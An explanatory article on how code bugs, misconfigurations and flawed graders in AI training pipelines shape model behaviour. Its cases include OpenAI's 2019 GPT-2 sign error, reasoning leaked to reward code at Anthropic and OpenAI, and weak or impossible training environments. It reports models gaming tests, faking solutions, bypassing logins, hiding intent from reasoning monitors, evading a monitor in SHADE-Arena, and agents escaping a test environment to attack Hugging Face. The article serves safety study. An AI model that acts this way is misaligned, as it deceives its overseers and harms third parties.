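# Programming errors and code review as safeguards against unintended AI behaviour

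## How a mistake in code becomes a model's behaviour

A programming error, or bug, is code that does something other than what its author intended. In most software it shows up as a crash or a plainly wrong output. In an artificial intelligence (AI) system it can also change how the system behaves, so that a chatbot loses track of its own plans or picks up a habit its makers never wanted. The usual safeguards are automated tests and code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before the team adopts it. Engineers developed both for programs whose rules people write line by line, but a modern language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers that training software adjusts while processing enormous amounts of text. Other software then uses the weights to produce answers. An error can occur in either kind of software, and how long its effects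 last depends largely on which kind it is in.

### The software around a model

Companies rarely publish all the software they use to build a model, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists separate programs for preparing data, training and evaluation. The data pipeline runs first, converting web pages and PDFs to plain text, deleting duplicates and mixing the sources in chosen proportions. An error there changes the text the model is trained on. For example, a faulty filter might discard every document that contains a table.

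The training library feeds this text to the model and adjusts the weights. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics and code, then a batch of long documents. A second library handled post-training, in which the model imitates worked examples, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and practises by reinforcement learning. Both libraries depend on compilers, chip drivers and general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, and any of these can be at fault. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 training errors that gave no warning. They traced about a third to the users' own code, another third to the frameworks, and the rest to mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and a few other places.

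Reinforcement learning needs its own software. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, explain that the model attempts a task using a given set of actions, such as running code or clicking buttons, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader, or reward code, may be a set of tests or a second language model with a marking scheme. Developers package the task, its tools and its grader as a training environment. In one example, the model has to build a pivot table in an imitation of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

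Developers measure the model with an evaluation setup built from similar parts. Its scores may not affect the weights, but people use them to decide what to release and what to fix, and the scores can be badly wrong. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. The grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and other tasks involved randomness that couldn't be reproduced exactly. After fixes, and with less restrictive software around the model, it scored 95%.

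Serving software runs the finished model for users. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random from the more likely candidates, appends it and repeats. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes running this process on three makes of chip, with the calculations for a single token split across many chips, so a lot can go wrong after training has ended.

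The harness is the software that surrounds all this and manages the model's context (the text it can currently see), tools and settings. It usually places a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the user's conversation. Although a system prompt is written in ordinary English, one sentence in it can change the model's behaviour as much as a line of code can.

### What a training step does

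Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The training library turns this into a penalty, the loss, which here is −ln 0.2 or about 1.6. (A probability of 1 would have cost nothing.) It then works out the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Every weight moves a small step the other way:

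new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The next time, "Paris" is slightly more likely. Training repeats this step many times, and the final weights are the starting values plus the sum of all the changes.

Reinforcement learning uses the same training process, but with scores in place of the reference text. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at one task and the library compares their scores. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25. The training step then makes the first attempt more probable and the others less so. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them, as Barber and Denain note. Because the calculation uses only the scores, it can also reinforce undeserved ones. The first attempt may have scored well by exploiting a gap in the grader without doing the task,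 which is called reward hacking, and the step would make that exploit more probable. A wrong sign in the code reverses the direction of training. In 2019, such an error at OpenAI steered its GPT-2 model towards the text that human raters liked least.

Correcting a fault in training code fixes later updates to the model's weights, but the effects of the earlier, faulty updates remain. The cleanest remedy is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the fault occurred. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. Faults found later are harder to undo. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, so if an error from the first week were found in the eighth,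 returning to a checkpoint from before the error would mean repeating most of the training.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rise in metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" style, which tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to the model's prompt in its coding tool to reduce the goblin references.

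A fault in serving software or a harness normally doesn't change the model's weights, and its effects end when someone fixes it. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to a lowered default setting, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic resolved the problems by fixing the bug and reversing the other two changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights were unaffected.

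However, serving code can pass its faults into the weights when it is also used in training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement in current reinforcement learning, where a serving program writes the model's attempts and a separate training program calculates the updates. Both programs load the same weights, but they assign different probabilities to the same token, partly because they round and order their sums differently. Any text the model produces can also pass its faults into the weights if it is later used as training data, which OpenAI thinks is one way the goblins spread.

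### Errors, settings, objectives and unauthorised changes

Only some of the failures along this route are programming errors. Suppose a company trains a model to tutor children in arithmetic. Its grader strips punctuation from answers before comparing them, so that "1,000" matches "1000". The grader's author made a programming error by forgetting that this also strips minus signs. The grader therefore accepts 7 when the correct answer is −7, and the model becomes unreliable with signs.

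A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a system whose code may be correct. For example, the grader might work properly, but someone types 200 instead of 2,000 as the maximum answer length in the settings file. Long solutions then stop partway and score zero, so the model learns to guess quickly.

The code and settings can also both be right while the objective is a bad choice. If the company rewards whatever answers children rate highest, the tutor stops explaining, because children like getting the answer straight away. OpenAI's goblins seem to be an example of this, since the company describes a reward with an unnoticed preference and mentions no fault in the code that calculated it.

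An employee with access to the live system prompt might quietly add a line that recommends a friend's textbook. The line works as the employee intended, but the change is unauthorised because the company never agreed to it.

The difference affects which check to choose. A reviewer who compares code with its stated purpose can find the missing minus sign. The same reviewer may never see the settings file, will find nothing wrong with code that rewards popularity as specified, and cannot object to a change that skips review. Researchers use these terms more loosely. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), uses "bug" for any imperfection in the data, the program or the framework that makes a system depart from its requirements.

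### Errors without symptoms

The tutor's missing minus signs are a silent error, which *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines as wrong computation or behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. In his 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts training with ordinary code, where a wrong argument often stops the program. Every line of training code can be valid even when the lines are put together incorrectly. The network usually still trains but performs somewhat worse, and nobody has a correctly trained one to compare it with.

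Developers watch the loss during training, but Jiang and colleagues consider it a poor way to detect errors because it also fluctuates in healthy runs and gives little indication of where a fault lies. An error in training the language model BLOOM went unnoticed for ten days while the loss looked normal.

Detecting these errors more reliably would need a test oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. This is easy for a program that sorts names, but learning systems often have no oracle. Zhang and colleagues' survey repeats an old remark by the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if the right answer were available. For example, no one can say what a model's weights should be after 4,000 training steps without running the same code again. Partial substitutes exist, such as doing the same calculation on two kinds of chip and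 comparing the results. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorted silent errors in the underlying libraries into nine types and found a fully general oracle for only one. The tool it introduced found 31 silent errors in PyTorch, 74% of them more than three years old. PyTorch has many users, so a lack of use is unlikely to explain why these errors lasted so long.

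Learning can also hide faults. In one of Karpathy's examples, a programmer mirrors some of the training images but forgets to change their labels to match. The network can learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its answers, so it still performs quite well. In another, the code mixes data from unrelated examples, and the network learns to ignore the data that doesn't belong. A trained model can also hide faults by recovering from errors. Anthropic said its tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This ability is useful in a product but makes tests less sensitive to faults.

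### The path of a code change

The tutor's punctuation fix shows where someone might have caught the error. An engineer notices that the grader rejects "1,000" and writes a line to strip punctuation. The engineer's local checking tools would flag a misspelt name or the wrong data type, but the line has neither fault.

The engineer then adds a unit test, which checks one small piece of code in isolation. The test confirms that "1,000" now matches "1000". A test with a negative number would expose the error, but the engineer who forgot about minus signs also chooses the test cases.

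The next step is a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the shared code. It shows the old lines beside the new ones and usually triggers all of the project's tests. An older test that includes −7 might fail at this point. For a change to a harness or a prompt, the tests can include evaluations of the model itself. Anthropic recommends running these evaluations on every change, and warns that they create false confidence when the tasks do not resemble real use.

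During review, a colleague reads the change and may think of a case that no test covers. This depends on what the colleague knows and can see, and the screen shows the one-line change but none of the answers it damages. After approval, the engineer merges the line into the shared code, where further tests can reveal a conflict between two changes that each worked alone.

Many teams then make a canary release, which sends a change to a small share of traffic first. This is a valuable check for serving software because it tests the change with real users and real load, and engineers can withdraw it. Rare faults can still go unnoticed. One of Anthropic's 2025 errors at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and a fault that rare is easy to miss among the ordinary bad answers. A canary release comes too late for the grader, which customers never use. The nearest equivalent is a short trial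 run of training in which somebody reads the attempts that scored well. Without a trial run, customers first encounter the error in a finished model, after training has built it into the weights.

A change can pass review and testing and still do harm. Anthropic acknowledged that the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and trial use by staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

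## Errors in the code that scores a model

Reinforcement learning optimises only for the scores, so an error in the reward code can produce a model that is very good at the wrong thing. The clearest documented case is OpenAI's sign error of 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment and the mistake.

### A reversed sign in GPT-2

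The team wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from novels in a cheerful style. Nobody can write a formula for cheerfulness, so paid labellers read each passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score continuations. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 over two million attempts so that its continuations scored higher. When this worked, labellers preferred the new model's text to the original model's 88% of the time.

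The reward model had only seen ordinary text, so its scores mean little for anything else. Left to chase them freely, GPT-2 would have drifted towards strings that scored well and made no sense. The team therefore charged it for drifting, and trained it to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

Here ρ is the original model and π is the model in training. E[r] is the average reward for π's outputs. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from ρ's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. This penalty is still common. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists steadier training, fluent text and less reward hacking as the usual reasons for it.

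A refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing what it did, reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. GPT-2 soon learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it started from. The labellers had been told to treat explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even in a cheerful continuation, so the reward model had learned to score it very low. Reversing the sign turned those very low scores into very high rewards.

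### Why the text stayed fluent

The objective has an exact solution. At the best π, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) must be the same for every output y. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model's probabilities are the original probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled to add up to one. A smaller β reduces the penalty for drifting from the original probabilities, which gives the reward more influence.

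Suppose GPT-2 could produce only three outputs and β is 0.5. The original model writes something pleasant with probability 0.69 (reward +1), something hostile with probability 0.30 (reward −1) and gibberish with probability 0.01 (reward 0). Each probability is multiplied by e^(reward/β), which is about 7.39 for pleasant text, about 0.135 for hostile text and 1 for gibberish. The results are about 5.10, 0.04 and 0.01, so pleasant text gets about 99% of the total.

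If the reward alone changes sign, the factors for pleasant and hostile text swap. The products become 0.09, 2.22 and 0.01, and hostile text gets about 96%. Gibberish stays below 1% because the penalty still discourages anything the original model rarely wrote.

Negating the whole objective turns the penalty into a bonus for drifting from the original model. The formula above now gives the worst choice, and the best choice puts all the probability on a single output. Always producing y scores −r(y) − β ln ρ(y), which is −0.81 for pleasant text, 1.60 for hostile text and 2.30 for gibberish. Gibberish scores highest because the original model almost never produced it.

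| Output | Original model | Correct objective | Reward negated | Whole objective negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 69% | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| Hostile | 30% | 0.8% | 96% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 100% |

The incentive to produce gibberish is much stronger in a real model. GPT-2's continuations were 24 tokens long. If the original model gave each token of some string a one-in-a-million chance, then at β = 0.5 the bonus for always producing that string would be about 166. By comparison, the team had scaled the reward model so that typical scores were within a few points of zero.

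Ziegler and colleagues explain that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the bug also flipped the KL penalty, so the text stayed natural. A reversed penalty should itself encourage gibberish. They do not print the faulty code, but their account makes sense if one reversal applied to the sum of reward and penalty and the other applied to the penalty alone. The penalty then changed sign twice and ended with the correct sign, while the reward changed sign once. This matches the "reward negated" column of the table, in which the model writes as well as before but produces what the labellers liked least.

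### How the team found out

The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. The safeguard would have let any labeller halt the training.

Such a cord suits an experiment in which labellers see fresh output from the model as it learns, as they did in part of the team's work. The labellers' ordinary ratings could not have corrected the error. If they had marked explicit text down, the reward model would have learned to score it lower, and the reversed sign would have rewarded the language model for writing more of it. The idea transfers less well to current training, where software or another language model scores most attempts and a person may never read them.

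A check before the run would have taken less effort. The team already had thousands of human choices, so an engineer could have run some preferred and rejected continuations through the new code and confirmed that the preferred ones usually scored higher. The check would have needed to use the final reward passed to the training step, because the reward model itself was working properly and would have passed. A refactor also provides a ready-made test oracle, which is rare in machine learning. The old and new code should give the same reward for the same text, and here they did not.

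The system's complexity probably made such mistakes more likely. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, describes software that collected labels, trained the reward model and trained GPT-2 all at once, so a bug in any component would break the whole system. The researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future, partly so they could debug one component at a time.

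### Could a reversed sign be catastrophic?

Some people who worry about extreme risks from AI took this incident as a warning. Most bugs make a system worse at its job, but a reversed sign can leave its skill intact and direct it at the outcome its makers least want. GPT-2 could do little worse than write offensive stories. A far more capable system might learn in detail what people value and then, because of one wrong sign, pursue the opposite. The result could be worse than anything an indifferent system would do, since that system would have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. On this view, an error that has already happened at a leading company deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is tiny, particularly as checking a few lines of code takes so little effort.

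The usual reply to concerns about a reversed objective is that developers would notice. A system that learned from scratch under one would behave oddly from the start, long before it could hide anything or resist being switched off, and most likely it would learn nothing useful. People who take the risk more seriously answer that a system might learn faster than expected, or that developers racing competitors might not be watching for the problem.

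Another weakness in the reply is that it assumes skills and goals develop together. GPT-2 could already write when its reward was reversed, and today's language models are also highly capable before reinforcement learning begins. Even so, a complete reversal would be hard to miss, because a coding model rewarded for failing tests would soon fail nearly all of them, and somebody would see this on a graph. A reversal in one training environment among many might last longer, but its effects would probably be narrower.

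Another objection is that a sign error would do this much harm only if the system had an accurate description of human values and everything except the sign worked. Reversing a poor description is more likely to produce useless behaviour than cruel behaviour. The GPT-2 objective is a small example. Its two signs can be wrong in three ways, two of which favour gibberish. The objection weakens as developers get better at teaching models what people value, because a sign error would then reverse a more accurate description.

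People also disagree about what to do with very small probabilities. Guesses in online discussions have ranged from about 1 in 30,000 to less than one in a million, and none is based on data. One side says that people may give such numbers only because they are reluctant to name smaller ones, and that the numbers are no basis for action. The other points out that sign errors do happen, unlike the invented threats in philosophers' examples. GPT-2 is evidence that sign errors get into training code, but it is much weaker evidence that one could remain in a powerful system until its release, since a single look at the output would reveal it.

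Anthropic's more recent scoring errors were harder to see, because the output looked normal.

### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI has found that models often openly state a plan to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model can read the reasoning and flag such plans. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than monitoring only actions and final answers.

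Monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour depends on the model having no incentive to make that reasoning look good. OpenAI warns that strong direct supervision of the reasoning can teach models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. Anthropic therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the scoring. The reward code should receive the model's actions and answers, but never its reasoning.

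To see why, suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task and cheats in all of them by altering the tests. In two attempts its reasoning mentions altering the tests, and in the other two it mentions only "getting the tests to pass". A grader that sees just the results is fooled each time and gives every attempt a 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. A grader that can also read the reasoning gives the two candid attempts 0 and the vague ones 1. Training then makes candour less likely and vagueness more likely, while the cheating continues. (If one of the attempts had been honest, training would have reinforced that as well, so a grader with access can also discourage some cheating.)

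Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed an error of this kind. The reward signal had taken the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The reward code had been able to read the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes, which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic had apparently overlooked a second leak in Opus 4.6 when it published its figure of less than 0.01% for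 that model.

Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments. A reviewer who read only the graders' code could have missed them. Anthropic also found other problems there, which it attributed to messy code building up over time. In response, the company froze changes to those environments in April and added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

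OpenAI made a similar mistake in some of the training of several recent models, when it accidentally let the language models that graded attempts see the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI discovered the mistake by building software to detect such leaks and running it on past training runs. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's own analysis of the incident.

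### What the leak does to the evidence

Exposure mainly makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has some habit of cheating. If the habit would show up somewhere in the reasoning 90% of the time, a clean set of transcripts lowers that chance to about 1%. If training has made the model reveal less, so that the habit would show up only 30% of the time, the same transcripts lower the chance only to about 7%.

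A confession is still strong evidence, perhaps stronger than before, because the model produced it against some pressure. However, a company deciding whether to release a model usually hopes to point to clean transcripts. After a leak, the company does not know whether the right figure is nearer to 90% or 30%, and it cannot find out by reading more transcripts.

Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete picture of its reasoning, because studies have often found models leaving out unflattering information. Its safety case relies mostly on a narrower claim, that if a model needs to think through many steps to do something, those steps have to appear in its written reasoning. A complicated covert plan should therefore leave traces.

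This narrower claim probably holds up better after a leak. Training can easily remove a stray remark about motives, since the model solves the task just as well without it, but removing a step that the model needs would lower its reward.

### Whether it changed the models

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

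SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task together without arousing the suspicion of a weaker model that monitors it. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs, more often than earlier models. With extended reasoning switched off, it succeeded in only 16%, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the model writes while it reasons, rather than from general skill at sabotage. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

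One would expect this if training had punished candid reasoning, but the models differ in many other ways. Anthropic's system card suggests two other causes. Its models first learn to reason by imitating transcripts from earlier models, and some much earlier models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The models also sometimes write reasoning-like text in their visible answers, where training favours a presentable style that could spread to the reasoning. Anthropic offered these explanations before it disclosed the larger leak, so they are alternatives to the leak as a cause but do not rule it out.

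One argument that exposing the reasoning to graders had no effect is based on the kinds of task involved. A grader that only compares spreadsheet cells with a reference solution gives the same score whatever the model wrote in its reasoning, even if it receives the full text, so training does not penalise the reasoning. This holds for such graders, but Anthropic's risk update mentions that the reward code included preference models in some cases. These are networks that predict which answer people would favour, and one could easily give a lower score to an attempt that announces a shortcut. Without knowing how many of the 8% involved a preference model, it is hard to say how much pressure training put on the reasoning.

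Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It took about 11,000 mathematics transcripts and trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase. Both did about equally well on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, so the original wording did not contain hidden information that the paraphrase removed. The test would not detect a model that left something out of its reasoning.

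OpenAI did more to measure the effect of its own leak. It compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference. A separate score for how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no change in that score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

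Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that news of the leak would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these methods to detect. The graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. If two such graders already disagree on 3% of attempts, an extra 1% caused by the reasoning could go undetected.

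The review describes how a small effect might still matter. In its example, the model mentions wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Since the grader scored 1.5% of attempts, this would happen in about 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Modern training runs are so large that this might be enough to teach the model to drop the remark, while the rest of its reasoning and the overall score would look the same. Redwood estimates a chance of around 3% that the leak suppressed signs of this sort.

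OpenAI also ran experiments that put pressure on reasoning directly. Nearly all of them used more affected samples than its released models had seen, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks rare admissions might be more sensitive to this pressure.

A large effect therefore looks unlikely at OpenAI. The effect on Anthropic's models is less clear, because the leak covered a share of training roughly five times as large and the company has said only that it is uncertain. Redwood also cautions against concentrating on these accidents, because imitation of earlier models and the spread of habits from answers to reasoning could easily do more damage, and fixing the reward code would not prevent either.

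### Would simple checks have found it?

Outside researchers have proposed reading a random sample of 100 episodes, looking at exactly what the reward code received. If a share p of all episodes has the fault, the chance that n random episodes include at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the larger Anthropic leak, p is 0.08, so the chance of missing it after reading 100 episodes is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. Someone reading just 36 episodes would have had a 95% chance of catching it. The smaller leak would have been harder to catch.

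| Leak | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 episodes include it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier leak in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row gives a low estimate of the number of episodes needed, since Anthropic gave 0.01% as an upper limit. At a tenth of that rate, the reader would need about 300,000 episodes.

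These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault whenever it appears. Somebody must have told them that the reasoning should be absent, since this may not be obvious to an engineer checking whether the tasks are solvable. A reader who overlooks half the cases still has a 98% chance of finding an 8% fault in 100 episodes, but would need about 60,000 to find the small one. They must also look at the text that the grader received, because a transcript viewer that shows the whole attempt would display the reasoning whether or not the grader received it.

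Sampling works better when it follows the structure of the system, for example by drawing episodes from each environment. If a wrong setting exposes the reasoning in every episode of one environment, reading a single episode from that environment is enough to find the error, however small the environment's share of training. A company with 2,000 environments would need to read only 2,000 episodes to cover each one, far fewer than 30,000. Sampling separately from early and late training would help catch a fault that appears near the end. Neither approach is guaranteed to catch the first Opus 4.6 error, which seems to have occurred only with a particular kind of request.

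Software is better than a person at finding a fault this rare. A program could search the grader's input in every episode for passages copied from the reasoning. It would miss a summary or a paraphrase, but it should easily find a leak that passes the text along unchanged.

These checks are easiest once training is under way. Before the first run there may be no representative set of episodes to sample from, so reading episodes at random is more likely to protect the next model than the current one. It would still have been worthwhile, because a check on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 could have kept the error from affecting Mythos Preview.

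The other proposal is a test that works earlier. An engineer takes a finished attempt, replaces the reasoning, leaves the actions and answer unchanged, and scores it again. If the reward code has no access to the reasoning, the score should not change. A few attempts from each environment are enough to start with, so engineers could run the test whenever someone changes a grader or its settings.

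The choice of replacement text matters because a polite paraphrase may leave the score unchanged even when the grader reads every word. It is better to insert a remark that training might punish, such as an admission that the answer came from altering the tests. The resulting score should be compared with the score for harmless reasoning of about the same length. The attempts should also cover different kinds of request, because a test on spreadsheets will not reveal a leak that occurs only in long reports on sensitive topics.

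Graders that are language models are harder to test because they may score the same attempt differently each time. Suppose the scores vary by about one point on a ten-point scale. If the inserted remark lowers the average by half a point, about 32 scorings of each version will make the difference twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Redwood considers a subtler case, in which reading the reasoning moves the score by one point only 1% of the time. The average then shifts by 0.01, and reaching the same threshold takes about 80,000 scorings of each version. The test is therefore good at finding a grader that reacts strongly to the reasoning, but it requires too many scorings to be practical for one that hardly reacts.

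An unchanged score also does not prove that the reasoning is hidden from the grader, which may receive it and ignore it, as a program that compares spreadsheet cells would. Training then puts no pressure on the reasoning, but the leak remains. If someone later adds a language model to judge the spreadsheet's presentation, that model will be able to read everything the grader receives, including the reasoning.

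## Faulty training environments and how they are vetted

A grader can receive the right text and still reward bad work. Its tests may be too weak to distinguish a real solution from a fake one, or the task may be impossible, so that only a fake solution can score. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that environments with these defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. Its evidence includes an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 of its own faulty environments.

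### How a weak test teaches a shortcut

A training task might ask for a function that identifies leap years. The environment's author writes three tests, which check that 2020 and 2024 return true and that 2023 returns false. A correct program passes, but so does one that returns true for every fourth year, which is wrong about 1900, and one that only checks whether the year is 2020 or 2024.

A colleague spots the problem with 1900 and adds that year as a fourth test. The new test catches the honest mistake but misses the fake, which correctly returns false for 1900 only because 1900 isn't on its list. Comparing the function with a trusted program on 1,000 random years would almost certainly catch both.

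| Program | Three original tests | With 1900 added | 1,000 random years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every fourth year | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Only 2020 and 2024 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Fake solutions like the one in the last row are common. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 successful hacks of automatically graded command-line tasks. In 62% of them, the solution passed the tests but contained no real logic.

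A model that can easily write the correct program gains little from a fake, but harder tasks are different. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 30% of the time and a shortcut always passes, but the model starts out using the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of the shortcut by

e^(η × (shortcut's pass rate − honest pass rate))

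where η sets the size of the update. If η is 0.5, the shortcut grows from 1% to half of all attempts in about 13 updates. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, this would take about 92 updates. If the task were impossible, it would take only 9.

Over those 13 updates the pass rate rises from 31% to 65%, so training would appear to be going well, but the share of attempts that really solve the task falls from 30% to 15%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments with a small neural network, where the grader accepted more and more answers while the share of correct ones eventually fell. It was impossible to tell correct answers from wrongly accepted ones using the training record alone, so someone had to check a sample by other means.

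### Tasks with no honest solution

When a task is impossible, every honest attempt scores zero. If one attempt in the group successfully fakes a result, training reinforces only that attempt.

Anthropic found faulty tasks when it examined the training of Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026. The model had to operate mock websites and applications, some of which had flaws that blocked the intended solution. It made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords and bypassed logins, justifying this on the grounds that the environment was only a simulation. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning. In the affected kinds of task, they fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% as training went on, so the graders probably weren't rewarding this behaviour consistently.

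The same incentive exists in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were taking a test of hacking skill when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed with each other on a message board came from the hardest 22%.

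The scoring may have made this worse. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined it with two coauthors, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that couldn't answer a question received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If failing scores 0, passing scores 1, and cheating succeeds with probability q, then cheating scores q on average, which is more than admitting failure. To make honesty the better choice, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed q/(1 − q), which is about 0.11 if cheating works 10% of the time and 1 if it works half the time.

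Developers can also use impossible tasks to teach the opposite habit. Anthropic takes ordinary environments, deliberately blocks the solution, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments like this and another without them. It chose the second version because staff found it more usable, partly because it asked fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave those environments out. In simulated scenarios that tempted models to explain away inconvenient evidence, a copy trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

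Anthropic uses a similar set-up to test models. The system card for Mythos Preview describes asking them to do impossible things on a computer, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user the email is missing rather than write one and forward it. Mythos Preview made up workarounds like this less often than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6.

### How the habit spreads

One fault can affect many environments if they share software. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model being trained to complete half-written programs so that they passed all their tests. It found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. A monitoring model flagged the cheating, and the rate of hacking fell sharply after staff patched the bugs behind each hack.

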